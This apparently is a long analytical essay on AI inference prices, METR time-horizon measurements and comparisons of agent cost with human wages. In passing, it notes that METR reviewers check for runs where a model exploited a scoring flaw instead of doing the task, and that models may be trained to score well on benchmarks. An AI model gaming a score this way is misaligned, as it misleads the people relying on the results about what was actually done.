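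A larger uncertainty is whether performance per dollar is the right measure for inference, which often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Li, 2026) compares this growth with a 2.6-fold rise in computing capacity, so the amount of agent work per unit of computing capacity rose about 1.8-fold. If new chips produced much of that gain, and something similar happened in 2024 and 2025, the figure of 3 for algorithmic progress includes some hardware progress.

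The choice of sample matters more. Without the filter that removes outclassed models, the price of open models on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of only 1.2 per year, which is less than the improvement in chips. Gundlach and colleagues point out that developers also optimise for other goals, such as speed. The filter is reasonable for a buyer who always picks the best offer, but it also favours models that improved on earlier ones. A threefold yearly gain therefore describes the best open models rather than the typical new release.

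Some of the gain also comes from using more compute in training. A developer can train a small model for much longer than would be efficient if only training compute mattered, or distil a larger model into a smaller one, and then use less compute each time the model runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times as much training compute can cut inference compute by a factor of about 10. Users benefit from this saving, but it doesn't require a better algorithm.

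Gundlach and colleagues cite a study to support their figure. It found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025 with hardware held constant. If that is the total over two years, the gain is only about 1.8-fold per year. About 3-fold per year is a plausible central estimate for algorithms, but the range around it is wide.

### Why estimates differ so much

An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier, Snodin and colleagues, 2025), found far faster declines. The price per token of the cheapest model at a given level of performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold per year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

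Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower rates. They counted the tokens each model used, they began a year later and so missed the early days of the market, and they had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. With fewer models, the cheapest one at a given performance level may change only a few times, so one unusually cheap release can produce a very high rate.

Epoch AI has since played down its own series. Denain wrote in February 2026 that the series leaves out reasoning models and tasks where longer outputs are useful, and that it is probably unusually vulnerable to distortion by models trained to score well on the benchmarks.

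The earlier comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5.2 at the same FrontierMath score shows how much the choice between tokens and dollars can matter:

| Measure | Change over eight months | Same pace over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 8.6 times fewer | 25 times fewer |
| Price per output token | 2.9 times higher | 4.9 times higher |
| Cost of the score | 3 times lower | 5.2 times lower |

Token prices alone would show this as a steep price rise, and token counts alone would overstate the saving fivefold. Two models are too few to establish a trend, though the example's yearly rate is at the low end of Denain's rough estimate of 5 to 10.

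### The record up to late 2026

Epoch AI's newer series measures the price of answering a question instead of the price of a token. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the price of achieving a given score fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year, across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold per year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games.

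The price of reaching a given score fell fastest just after a model first reached it, at a rate of 75-fold per year. Two years later, the rate had slowed to 4.7-fold per year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a score can briefly charge a premium. The developer of the first model to reach it also probably aimed for the highest score, with little regard for cost.

In the most striking example, the price fell much faster than average. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, did as well for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold drop. At the average rate, the price would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months.

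Much of that drop must come from using fewer tokens. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists Luna's price as $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, so $0.0004 buys at most about 70 output tokens. Luna must have answered these questions with almost no written reasoning.

An index of token prices misses savings of this kind, which may be one reason Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a far slower decline. Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single scale of capability, then estimated how the list price of a token changed at a fixed level of capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40% per year (95% interval 10% to 59%), which made tokens about 1.7 times cheaper each year.

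Nearly all of that decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. The price of a given model barely moved, so an index that followed the same models from month to month would have fallen only 7% per year. The decline occurred entirely in 2025. Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026, although the uncertainty interval is wide enough to allow a modest fall or rise.

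Zhu's index averages over all the benchmarked models on sale, while the other series follow the cheapest. That can't fully explain the gap, because Zhu also tracked the price of the cheapest token among models above two fixed levels of capability, and it fell only 1.6-fold and 2.3-fold per year. But for 56 models with records of use in 2025, the same kind of index fell about 7-fold in a year, or about 22-fold when Zhu gave more weight to the models people used most. The measured rate of decline seems to depend heavily on which models are in the sample.

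*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy CatalystNeuro, estimates that a given level of capability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. The estimate uses costs per task from Artificial Analysis, which account for the number of tokens each model needs.

| Estimate | Prices from | What it prices | Times cheaper per year |
|---|---|---|---|
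| Cottier and colleagues | April 2023 | Tokens from the cheapest model at a score | 9–900 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 | A benchmark run at a fixed score | 5–12 |
| Roodman and Bye | 2023 | An answer at a fixed score | 13 |
| CatalystNeuro | 2025 | A task at a fixed index score | About 30 |
| Zhu | January 2025 | Tokens from all benchmarked models, adjusted for capability | 1.7 |

The estimates that count tokens per answer are closest to what a user pays for a result. They put the fall in price at between about 5-fold and 30-fold per year.

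### Rising spending at the frontier

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year over the same period that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell. These rates are rough because they are based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark.

The two trends are compatible because one tracks the price of a fixed score and the other tracks the price of the record score. Suppose last year's best score cost $1 per question. If the price of that score falls to a fifth and the cost of the record triples, last year's score now costs $0.20 and the new record costs $3. Someone content with last year's quality saves 80%, while someone who always buys the best pays three times as much. Neither is necessarily using an inefficient model, since the new record costs 15 times as much to reach as the old one does at today's prices.

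Buyers can save a lot of money by accepting a somewhat lower score. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis scored Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and Muse Ember at 36. Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task. This compares two models at one date, so it doesn't measure a decline in price over time.

The same pattern appears on long tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) estimates that the average attempt took 94 minutes of model time and cost $48. The cost per solved task ranged from $19 with Hunyuan hy4 to $838 with GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model. This comparison favours Hunyuan hy4 because it solved fewer tasks, and probably the easier ones.

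Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the improvement in scores was associated with higher spending. They fitted the trend in scores with and without the cost of the run as a control. Controlling for cost reduced the yearly improvement by about half on GPQA Diamond, by 15% on Mock AIME, and by about 19% on SWE-bench Verified, though the SWE-bench figure again rests on 13 data points.

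Spending more accounts for a large share of the progress on one benchmark and a small share on the others, which supports both sides of the dispute over longer tasks. But the estimates are correlations, and a model that costs more to run may also be better for other reasons, such as more careful training. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning improved mathematics and programming without directly raising inference costs, which is hard to reconcile with Ord's argument that reinforcement learning helped mainly by letting models write more.

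A task that is expensive when an AI first completes it can soon become much cheaper. Denain gives the example of a complex web interface that an AI can first reproduce for $50,000. If the price fell tenfold each year, it would be $500 after two years. At the fivefold rate, it would be $2,000. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier argues that new capabilities are harder to prepare for because testing them at the frontier is expensive and the same performance soon becomes cheap.

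### Prices, costs and useful work

A price includes the seller's margin. If a company cuts its margin from 60% of the price to 20%, the price halves even though the cost of serving the model hasn't changed. Over one year, that could turn a fivefold technical gain into a tenfold price drop. Over five years, the same margin cut would increase the average yearly factor of price decline by only about 15%. Price wars and selling below cost to win customers therefore distort short price records the most.

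List prices can also differ from what customers pay. Zhu notes that discounts for caching, batch processing and large contracts are mostly absent from the public record. If those discounts grew, actual prices fell faster than list prices. Gundlach and colleagues left out some price increases, which they attribute to cheap providers no longer serving older models. This omission biases their results in the other direction, toward a faster price decline.

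Benchmarks may exaggerate how good the cheap models are, because developers can train small models on material that resembles the tests. Zhu looked for signs of this by checking whether newer models did unexpectedly well on particular benchmarks, given their other scores. They did on six of the nine benchmarks that this method could test. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged but lowered the estimated rate of decline, from a factor of 1.7 per year to 1.4 in Zhu's main estimate, and from 2.4 to 1.5 in a version that treated the capability scores as exact.

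Even without contamination, a cheaper model that matches another model's score on one test may not fully replace it. Luna's token price was a fifth of that of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship from eleven weeks earlier. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* reports that Luna scored higher on nine of the 23 benchmarks with results for both models and lower on the other 14. A price record for any of the nine would show at least a fivefold drop in the token price within three months, while a record for any of the other 14 might show no drop.

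The largest gap in the evidence concerns long tasks. The benchmarks in Roodman and Bye's series are mathematics questions, science questions and games. Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task, but the data did not establish a decline. They did not rule one out either, because the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026 and the sample included only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. Denain suspects that models below some minimum size will never be strong general agents, however well their developers distil them. If so, the price of agent work could stop falling well before the price of short answers does.

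Costs per completed long task are available for particular dates. Arize, a software vendor, cites results from AA-Briefcase, a set of professional tasks that Artificial Analysis published in June 2026. The strongest model cost about $31 per task and got everything right on 3% of tasks, which works out to roughly $1,000 per fully correct result.

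## Tests that measure task length in human working time

Whether $1,000 is a lot to pay for a correct result depends on how much work the task involves. METR measures this by timing people as they do the task. Its time horizon, which the half-life model was meant to explain, is the best-known measure of the length of tasks AI agents can complete.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to do its tasks as quickly as they can. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the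 time from its own quality checks.

METR then tries the model on a small set of development tasks to choose a suitable harness, and runs it six independent times on each task in a larger test set. Software scores the results. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, and METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success as a function of human time. It can be written as:

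**success rate at length *t* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ)**

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ equals one quarter.

GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's original tasks, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Together with its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, this implies that *b* is about 0.81. With that value, the curve predicts that GPT-5 will succeed on 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

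On the same curve, the 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

### Difficulty and running time

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go and have less to look up. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree in hours, for example, but a time horizon would count the weeks that a human engineer would need. The days-long runs that Anthropic describes for Fable 5.2 therefore can't be compared with time horizons.

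METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people or agents could each take one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

### The trend and its revisions

METR's original paper found that the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates with a larger set of tasks, 228 instead of 170:

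| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

The first row barely changed, partly because METR did not retest the oldest models and kept their earlier scores. In the other rows, growth looks faster because the new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones. The estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 35%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It also changed the software that runs the tests, but three models had almost the same horizons on the new tasks with the old and new software.

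A 55% change for the same model shows how much the figures depend on the choice of tasks. They also depend on how the results are analysed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularisation, a technique that stops a fitted curve from becoming too extreme. Correcting the mistake in March 2026 lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

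These are some of the estimates on the revised tasks. All but the last are from before the correction:

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

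The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March thought that was much too conservative. Still, Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the test has few very long tasks and Opus 4.6 had nearly saturated it.

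METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than a model's 50% horizon to locate it precisely, including many that the model fails. The revised set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of them. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

On 20 November 2026, METR published newer results, with much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at METR's usual 50% success rate. Faisal also gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth per year. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, so the working-week figure is less certain than the shorter horizons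 of earlier models.

A LessWrong post on the January revision, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. A doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is longer than the 89 days in the table, but METR had changed the tasks again, so this is weak evidence of a slowdown.

### Errors in the human times

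METR's standard analysis treats the human time for each task as exact, even when it comes from one or two people or from a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with this uncertainty included, which widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. If all the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

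Leaving out failed human attempts probably makes the horizons too short. Someone who gives up on a task would usually have needed longer than the people who finished it, so averaging only the successful times makes the task look shorter than it is. Accounting for failures raised the horizons by 28–47%.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected because an error that affects every task equally multiplies all the horizons by the same factor, which leaves their growth rate unchanged.

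An error that grows with task length would distort the doubling time. Suppose METR's strongest people tended to do the hardest tasks, and took eight hours to do work that would take a typical professional 16. A measured rise in the horizon from one hour to eight would then be a true rise from one hour to 16. That is four doublings instead of three over the same period, so the true doubling time would be a quarter shorter. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data. Guessed times for long tasks could also bias the trend, in either direction.

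Equal proportional increases in human time also may not represent equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI models at each length, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

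This may have exaggerated progress in 2023 and 2024, when the best models passed through that range. It can't explain the growth since then, because difficulty rose almost steadily above 30 minutes.

### How budgets change the horizon

A time horizon also depends on how many tokens the agent may use. AISI measured this on its narrow cybersecurity tasks by calculating each model's 80% horizon at several token budgets. At each budget, it counted a task as solved only if the agent solved it within that many tokens.

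Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the 80% horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. Older models gained less, so the larger budget also made progress look faster. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

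AISI had previously estimated that horizons on these tasks doubled every 4.7 months with the smaller budget. If that trend became 60% steeper, horizons would double about every 2.9 months and grow about 17-fold a year instead of 6-fold. This is only an illustration, because the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period than the comparison of budgets.

It is disputed whether longer tasks reflect better models or more spending, and these results show that both matter. Horizons grew even when every model had the same cap of 2.5 million tokens. Twenty times as many tokens lengthened the frontier horizon sevenfold, a gain that would take about 13 months of progress at the smaller budget.

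The evidence covers one kind of task, in which an agent can usually tell whether an attempt has worked. METR's own time horizons may be less sensitive to token budgets, because METR checks whether each model had enough tokens before publishing a result.

### Tokens needed for longer tasks

AISI also compared human time with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve each task. The data cover 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's cybersecurity tasks. In both sets, the minimum followed a power law:

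**fewest tokens = constant × (human time)ᵃ**

The exponent *a* was roughly 0.7–1.0, so when the time a task takes a person doubles, the minimum number of tokens it needs grows by a factor of about 1.6 to 2. Because the pattern holds even for the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, AISI suggests that the minimum reflects the work a task requires and not just inefficiency in the agents. Individual tasks varied widely around the trend.

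However, AISI also gives some round figures that don't fit this range. It puts the cost of a one-minute task at thousands of tokens, an hour-long task at millions and a week's work at billions. A thousandfold increase in tokens for a 60-fold increase in time implies an exponent of about 1.7. If a one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens, the different exponents imply:

| Exponent | One-hour task | 40-hour task |
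|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 88,000 tokens | 1.2 million |
| 1.0 | 300,000 | 12 million |
| 1.7 | 5.3 million | 2.8 billion |

Rounding could explain part of the difference for the one-hour task. If the one-minute task took 20,000 tokens, an exponent of 1.0 would give 1.2 million for the one-hour task. But the 40-hour task would then take 48 million tokens, still far short of billions.

More likely, the two sets of figures describe different things. The power law is for the success that used the fewest tokens among up to 20 models, while the round figures may describe what an ordinary agent uses. An ordinary agent keeps rereading its history, so its token use can grow faster than the number of steps. The figure for a week's work is also close to the billion tokens that one model used on MirrorCode.

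The budget experiment supports the same conclusion. If 20 times as many tokens make the 80% horizon seven times as long, the token budget has to grow in proportion to the horizon raised to the power of about 1.5. For the model whose horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours, the exponent is about 1.7. Succeeding on 80% of tasks takes many more tokens than the luckiest run needs, and the extra amount seems to grow with the length of the task.

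The fitted exponent may also be too low. A task enters the data only if some agent solved it within its token limit, which leaves out the long tasks that need the most tokens, so the range of 0.7–1.0 is best treated as a rough minimum for tasks that agents have already solved. A budget for a longer task should allow for steeper growth. If the exponent is above 1, tokens per hour of human work rise as tasks get longer.

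### Tidy tasks and people new to the project

METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and software can score them. METR acknowledges that most jobs are not like this. In its original paper, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the results as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. METR also found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but the lengths of the horizons were very different. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

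METR's human times also come from people who have never seen the project. An employee who already knows the code might take 20 minutes to finish a task that takes a contractor two hours. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer. So an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models have made some progress on this task, with METR rating Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below" it. Models did worse than people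 at scoring philosophical arguments. METR can't yet say how quickly models are improving at tasks that depend on judgement because it has only a few of them.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons based on METR's data greatly overstate what AI can do in real research work. Naam compared these horizons with ones based on records of tasks that OpenAI and Google employees gave to models. At 80% success, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as those from Google's. Faisal puts the horizons from company records at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google, so the METR-based horizons would be roughly 9 hours and 6 hours.

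Naam inferred those longer horizons, which METR did not measure, from each model's score on an index of many benchmarks, and this adds uncertainty. Some of the gap probably comes from employees knowing their own projects. Critics also said some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible. That could greatly affect the horizon at 80% success, because if a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would never exceed 80%.

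The difference in growth rates that Naam found is harder to explain this way. If employees always worked six times as fast as METR's contractors, the internal horizon would be six times shorter but would grow at the same rate. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the METR-based one. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but if the difference persists, progress on METR's tasks will be a poor guide to progress on everyday research work.

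## Comparisons of agent cost with human labour

A software engineer costs about $120 per hour in METR's data, so $1,000 buys a little over eight hours of work. An agent that costs $1,000 per correct result is therefore cheaper than a person only on tasks that take the person longer than that.

The cost ratio of a task is the inference cost of completing it divided by the cost of paying a person to do it. This ratio is a better measure of how economical agents are than inference cost alone, because longer tasks cost more whoever does them. If the ratio rises as agents take on longer tasks, they are becoming less competitive with people on cost, even as they become more capable.

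### Ord's estimates of hourly cost

In December 2025, Ord argued that there was moderate evidence that the hourly cost of AI agents was rising. He defined this as the cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon divided by the time the task takes a human. If the time horizon and the cost of such a task both triple every year, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost grows faster, METR's trend shows what agents can do regardless of cost, and the length of tasks they can do affordably will fall further behind it.

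Ord used a chart that METR published with its GPT-5 results, which shows how each model's horizon grows as the spending limit per task rises. METR's total spending on each model was unsuitable because METR keeps running a model until its performance levels off, and sometimes goes far past that point. Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. Ord marked two points on each model's curve. At the "sweet spot", the curve just touches the line for the model's lowest hourly cost. At the "saturation point", the curve's slope has fallen to 0.1, so spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only about 1%.

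Some of his readings were:

| Worker | Point on the curve | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |
| Human engineer | Cheapest point | $120 |

By these readings, GPT-5 needed a spending limit of about $10 per task to reach a 45-minute horizon and $240 to reach two hours, so a horizon 2.7 times as long took 25 times the spending. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spots and the saturation points. Ord concluded that unsustainable growth in inference spending caused part of METR's trend.

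Ord acknowledged weaknesses in this evidence. METR had estimated o3 and GPT-5 prices from those of o1, an especially expensive model, and he suspected the true costs were several times lower. Those two models account for much of the upward trend. The chart also covered only a few models, and he did not plot hourly cost against release date. A second METR chart, which used tokens instead of dollars, showed the same correlation but a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the rest. In a later comment, he said the data were enough to raise the question but not to answer it.

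In a reply for Epoch AI, Denain adds that every model in the analysis was state of the art when it came out. The figures therefore don't reflect how the price of the same performance falls afterwards. If that price fell fivefold a year, o3's $350 would drop to $70 within a year.

### Larger tasks or more spending per hour of work

Ryan Greenblatt's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Redwood Research, February 2026) separates two reasons for rising inference bills. Agents may be doing larger jobs, which would also cost more if people did them, or they may be using more compute for each hour of human work they replace. Greenblatt would use the term "inference scaling" only for the second case.

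With a wage of $120 per hour, the difference looks like this:

| Case | Task length | Human cost | Agent cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | $120 | $4 | 3.3% |
| New model, larger task only | 8 hours | $960 | $32 | 3.3% |
| New model, more compute per hour | 8 hours | $960 | $480 | 50% |

Both new models have an eight-hour horizon. Developers could repeat the first kind of improvement indefinitely without making agents less competitive, but repeating the second even once would raise the cost ratio another 15-fold and make the agent more than seven times as expensive as a person.

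Greenblatt expects each model's cost to rise roughly in proportion to task length at first, as a person's does. Beyond some length, further increases take more and more compute. Better models mostly extend the range of task lengths over which cost stays proportional, and Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind. One likely exception was the work that achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably used much more compute relative to human cost. The curves in the post plot invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but aren't evidence of which kind of progress occurred.

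A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the post doubted that the proportional range would extend as far in ordinary work. An engineer on a four-hour job spends much of the time working out what the job is, and uses knowledge of the product and its users to rule out bad approaches. An agent without that knowledge may try many more wrong approaches as the job gets larger. Tests with clear instructions would not measure this extra cost.

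### A reanalysis of METR's data

Another reader suggested checking whether inference costs double faster than time horizons do. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, which credits Greenblatt with the ideas behind it, reanalysed METR's public data to make a closely related comparison. For each model, it took successful runs on tasks whose length was between 0.79 and 1.29 times the model's 50% horizon, estimated the cost of those runs from their token counts, and divided it by the cost of human labour.

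The median ratio of agent cost to human cost was about 3% for the frontier models of the time, or $3.60 for each hour of human work costing $120. The ratio showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours, and wider and narrower ranges of task length gave the same result. Ratios at the 80% horizon were also well below 100% and showed no upward trend, though o1-preview and o1 were noticeably more expensive at that horizon.

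The reanalysis also asked how fast horizons would have grown if buyers had refused to pay more than a set fraction of the human cost. It calculated:

**chance of an affordable success = chance of success × chance that a successful run costs less than the cap**

The affordable horizon is the longest task for which this chance is at least 50%. It doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether there was no cap or a cap of a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of the human cost. Tighter caps shortened the horizon somewhat but hardly changed its growth rate. One weakness is that the strictest caps removed some models, so the trend under those caps follows the cheaper models.

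If the ratio of agent cost to human cost stays the same while the horizon doubles every 3.0 to 3.3 months, the cost of a task at the horizon grows 12- to 16-fold per year. People whose spending on agents rises sharply may simply be giving them much larger tasks.

### Why the two analyses disagree

The reanalysis argues that Ord's method does not give the hourly cost of any actual set of tasks, because it divides the maximum an agent may spend on any one task by the 50% horizon, and these two numbers describe different tasks.

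METR fits its curve to the results on all tasks, so a success on an eight-hour task can lengthen a two-hour horizon. Suppose raising the spending limit from $10 to $240 lets an agent solve a few eight-hour tasks, and this moves its fitted horizon from 45 minutes to two hours. Dividing the $240 limit by the two-hour horizon gives $120 per hour, even though the agent may still solve two-hour tasks for $2 each, as it did before.

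GPT-5 succeeded on tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but under Ord's method it needs a spending limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Above $10, most of the growth in its horizon came from tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Across models, Ord's method gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times higher than the median for successful runs near the horizon. Errors that vary this much between models could create a false trend in hourly costs as well as misstate their level.

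Even Ord's own method gives lower figures with the newer data. The reanalysis applied a simplified version of it, using the limit each model needed to reach 95% of its full horizon, and got $5 to $59 per hour, below the human rate of $120.

Ord's argument is partly right. METR's published horizons do depend on expensive runs, and a buyer who capped every task at $10 would not get GPT-5's full horizon. But these runs can still cost much less than a person. If an agent completes an eight-hour task for $50, that is about 5% of the engineer's $960.

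### What the 3% figure leaves out

The main results of the reanalysis cover successful runs only, while a buyer pays for failures too. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* and its owner can retry independently, then:

**cost per success = cost of a successful run + cost of a failed run × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p***

At the 50% horizon, the buyer pays for an average of one failure per success. If a successful run costs 3% as much as human labour, the total cost per success is 6% of the human cost when failures cost the same as successes, and 33% when they cost ten times as much. The reanalysis found that including failures raised the median ratio of agent cost to human cost for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but hardly changed it for most other models. However, a few very expensive failures may barely change the median, and the buyer still has to pay for them.

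Retrying also can't help with tasks the agent always fails. If a person has to do the failed half, the total is 53% of the original human cost (3% for the agent and 50% for the person). Making inference free would save only three more percentage points.

The comparison also favours the agent because METR mostly times people who are new to a project. In its original study, METR's contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers on four issues from one of METR's own code repositories. At equal wages, an agent that costs 3% as much as the contractor would cost 15–54% as much as the maintainer. Maintainers also spent an average of 3.5 minutes reviewing each of the agents' attempts. Three of the four issues took them only five minutes to fix, and on jobs that small, review costs far more than inference.

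METR recorded only a total token count for most runs, so the reanalysis estimated inference cost by multiplying that count by the simple average of the input and output prices. This assumes that agents read and write equal amounts, but they usually read much more than they write. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the simple average is $24 per million tokens. A run with 95% input would cost $9.60 per million at full price, or about $2.20 if all the input came from a cache. The method may therefore greatly overstate the cost of long runs, if METR's counts include everything the model reread. The assumption worked reasonably well on a few tasks for which METR had recorded the exact cost.

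The prices came from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, which listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at twice Anthropic's own price. An error of that size barely affects a claim that agents cost far less than people, but a few such errors could distort a trend across models.

The harness is a more serious problem for the trend, because METR chooses one to suit each model. In its original study, o1 ran in a harness that made it propose six actions at every step and rate each one twice. This would make o1 look expensive for reasons unrelated to the model. If the early reasoning models had used a simpler harness, their costs might have been lower, and costs might then have appeared to rise with later models.

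There are also few tasks near each horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original set had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range in which the best models advanced during 2025. METR has since added tasks, but the main analysis uses only tasks of 2.8 to 4.6 hours for a model with a 3.6-hour horizon.

On balance, the reanalysis makes a stronger case than Ord's reading of the chart. Its conclusion that successful runs cost much less than human labour would hold even with a severalfold error. Its finding of no upward trend is less certain because the harnesses and prices differ between models.

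Researchers could test Ord's claim decisively by running successive models in the same harness, on the same long tasks, at several spending limits. They would record the actual cost of every run, including failures, and count fresh input, cached input and output separately. They would also time people who know the project and include the cost of checking. Ord would be right if the cost per accepted result rose faster than the human cost as horizons grew.

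In AISI's budget experiment, horizons on cybersecurity tasks grew even with a fixed cap of 2.5 million tokens, but the experiment did not compare dollar costs with wages. The gotree run allows a rough comparison on a much longer task. It cost $251, while the estimated 2 to 17 weeks of human work would cost $9,600 to $81,600 at $120 per hour, so the run cost 0.3–2.6% as much as the human work. This was a single run on a task with unusually good tests, and it narrowly missed a perfect score.

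### Spending up to the human wage

If agents cost 3% as much as people, buyers could spend much more on each task and still save money. The reanalysis argues that any gains from this extra spending would add to METR's trend, so new abilities could arrive earlier than the trend implies, but not later.

The size of that gain depends on how quickly returns diminish. Greenblatt guesses that in some domains, especially where checking is easy, eight times as much compute doubles the horizon over a wide range. At that rate, a model starting from a 3% ratio could lengthen its horizon almost sixfold before it cost as much as a person. This one-time gain would equal about eight months of progress at the doubling times in the reanalysis.

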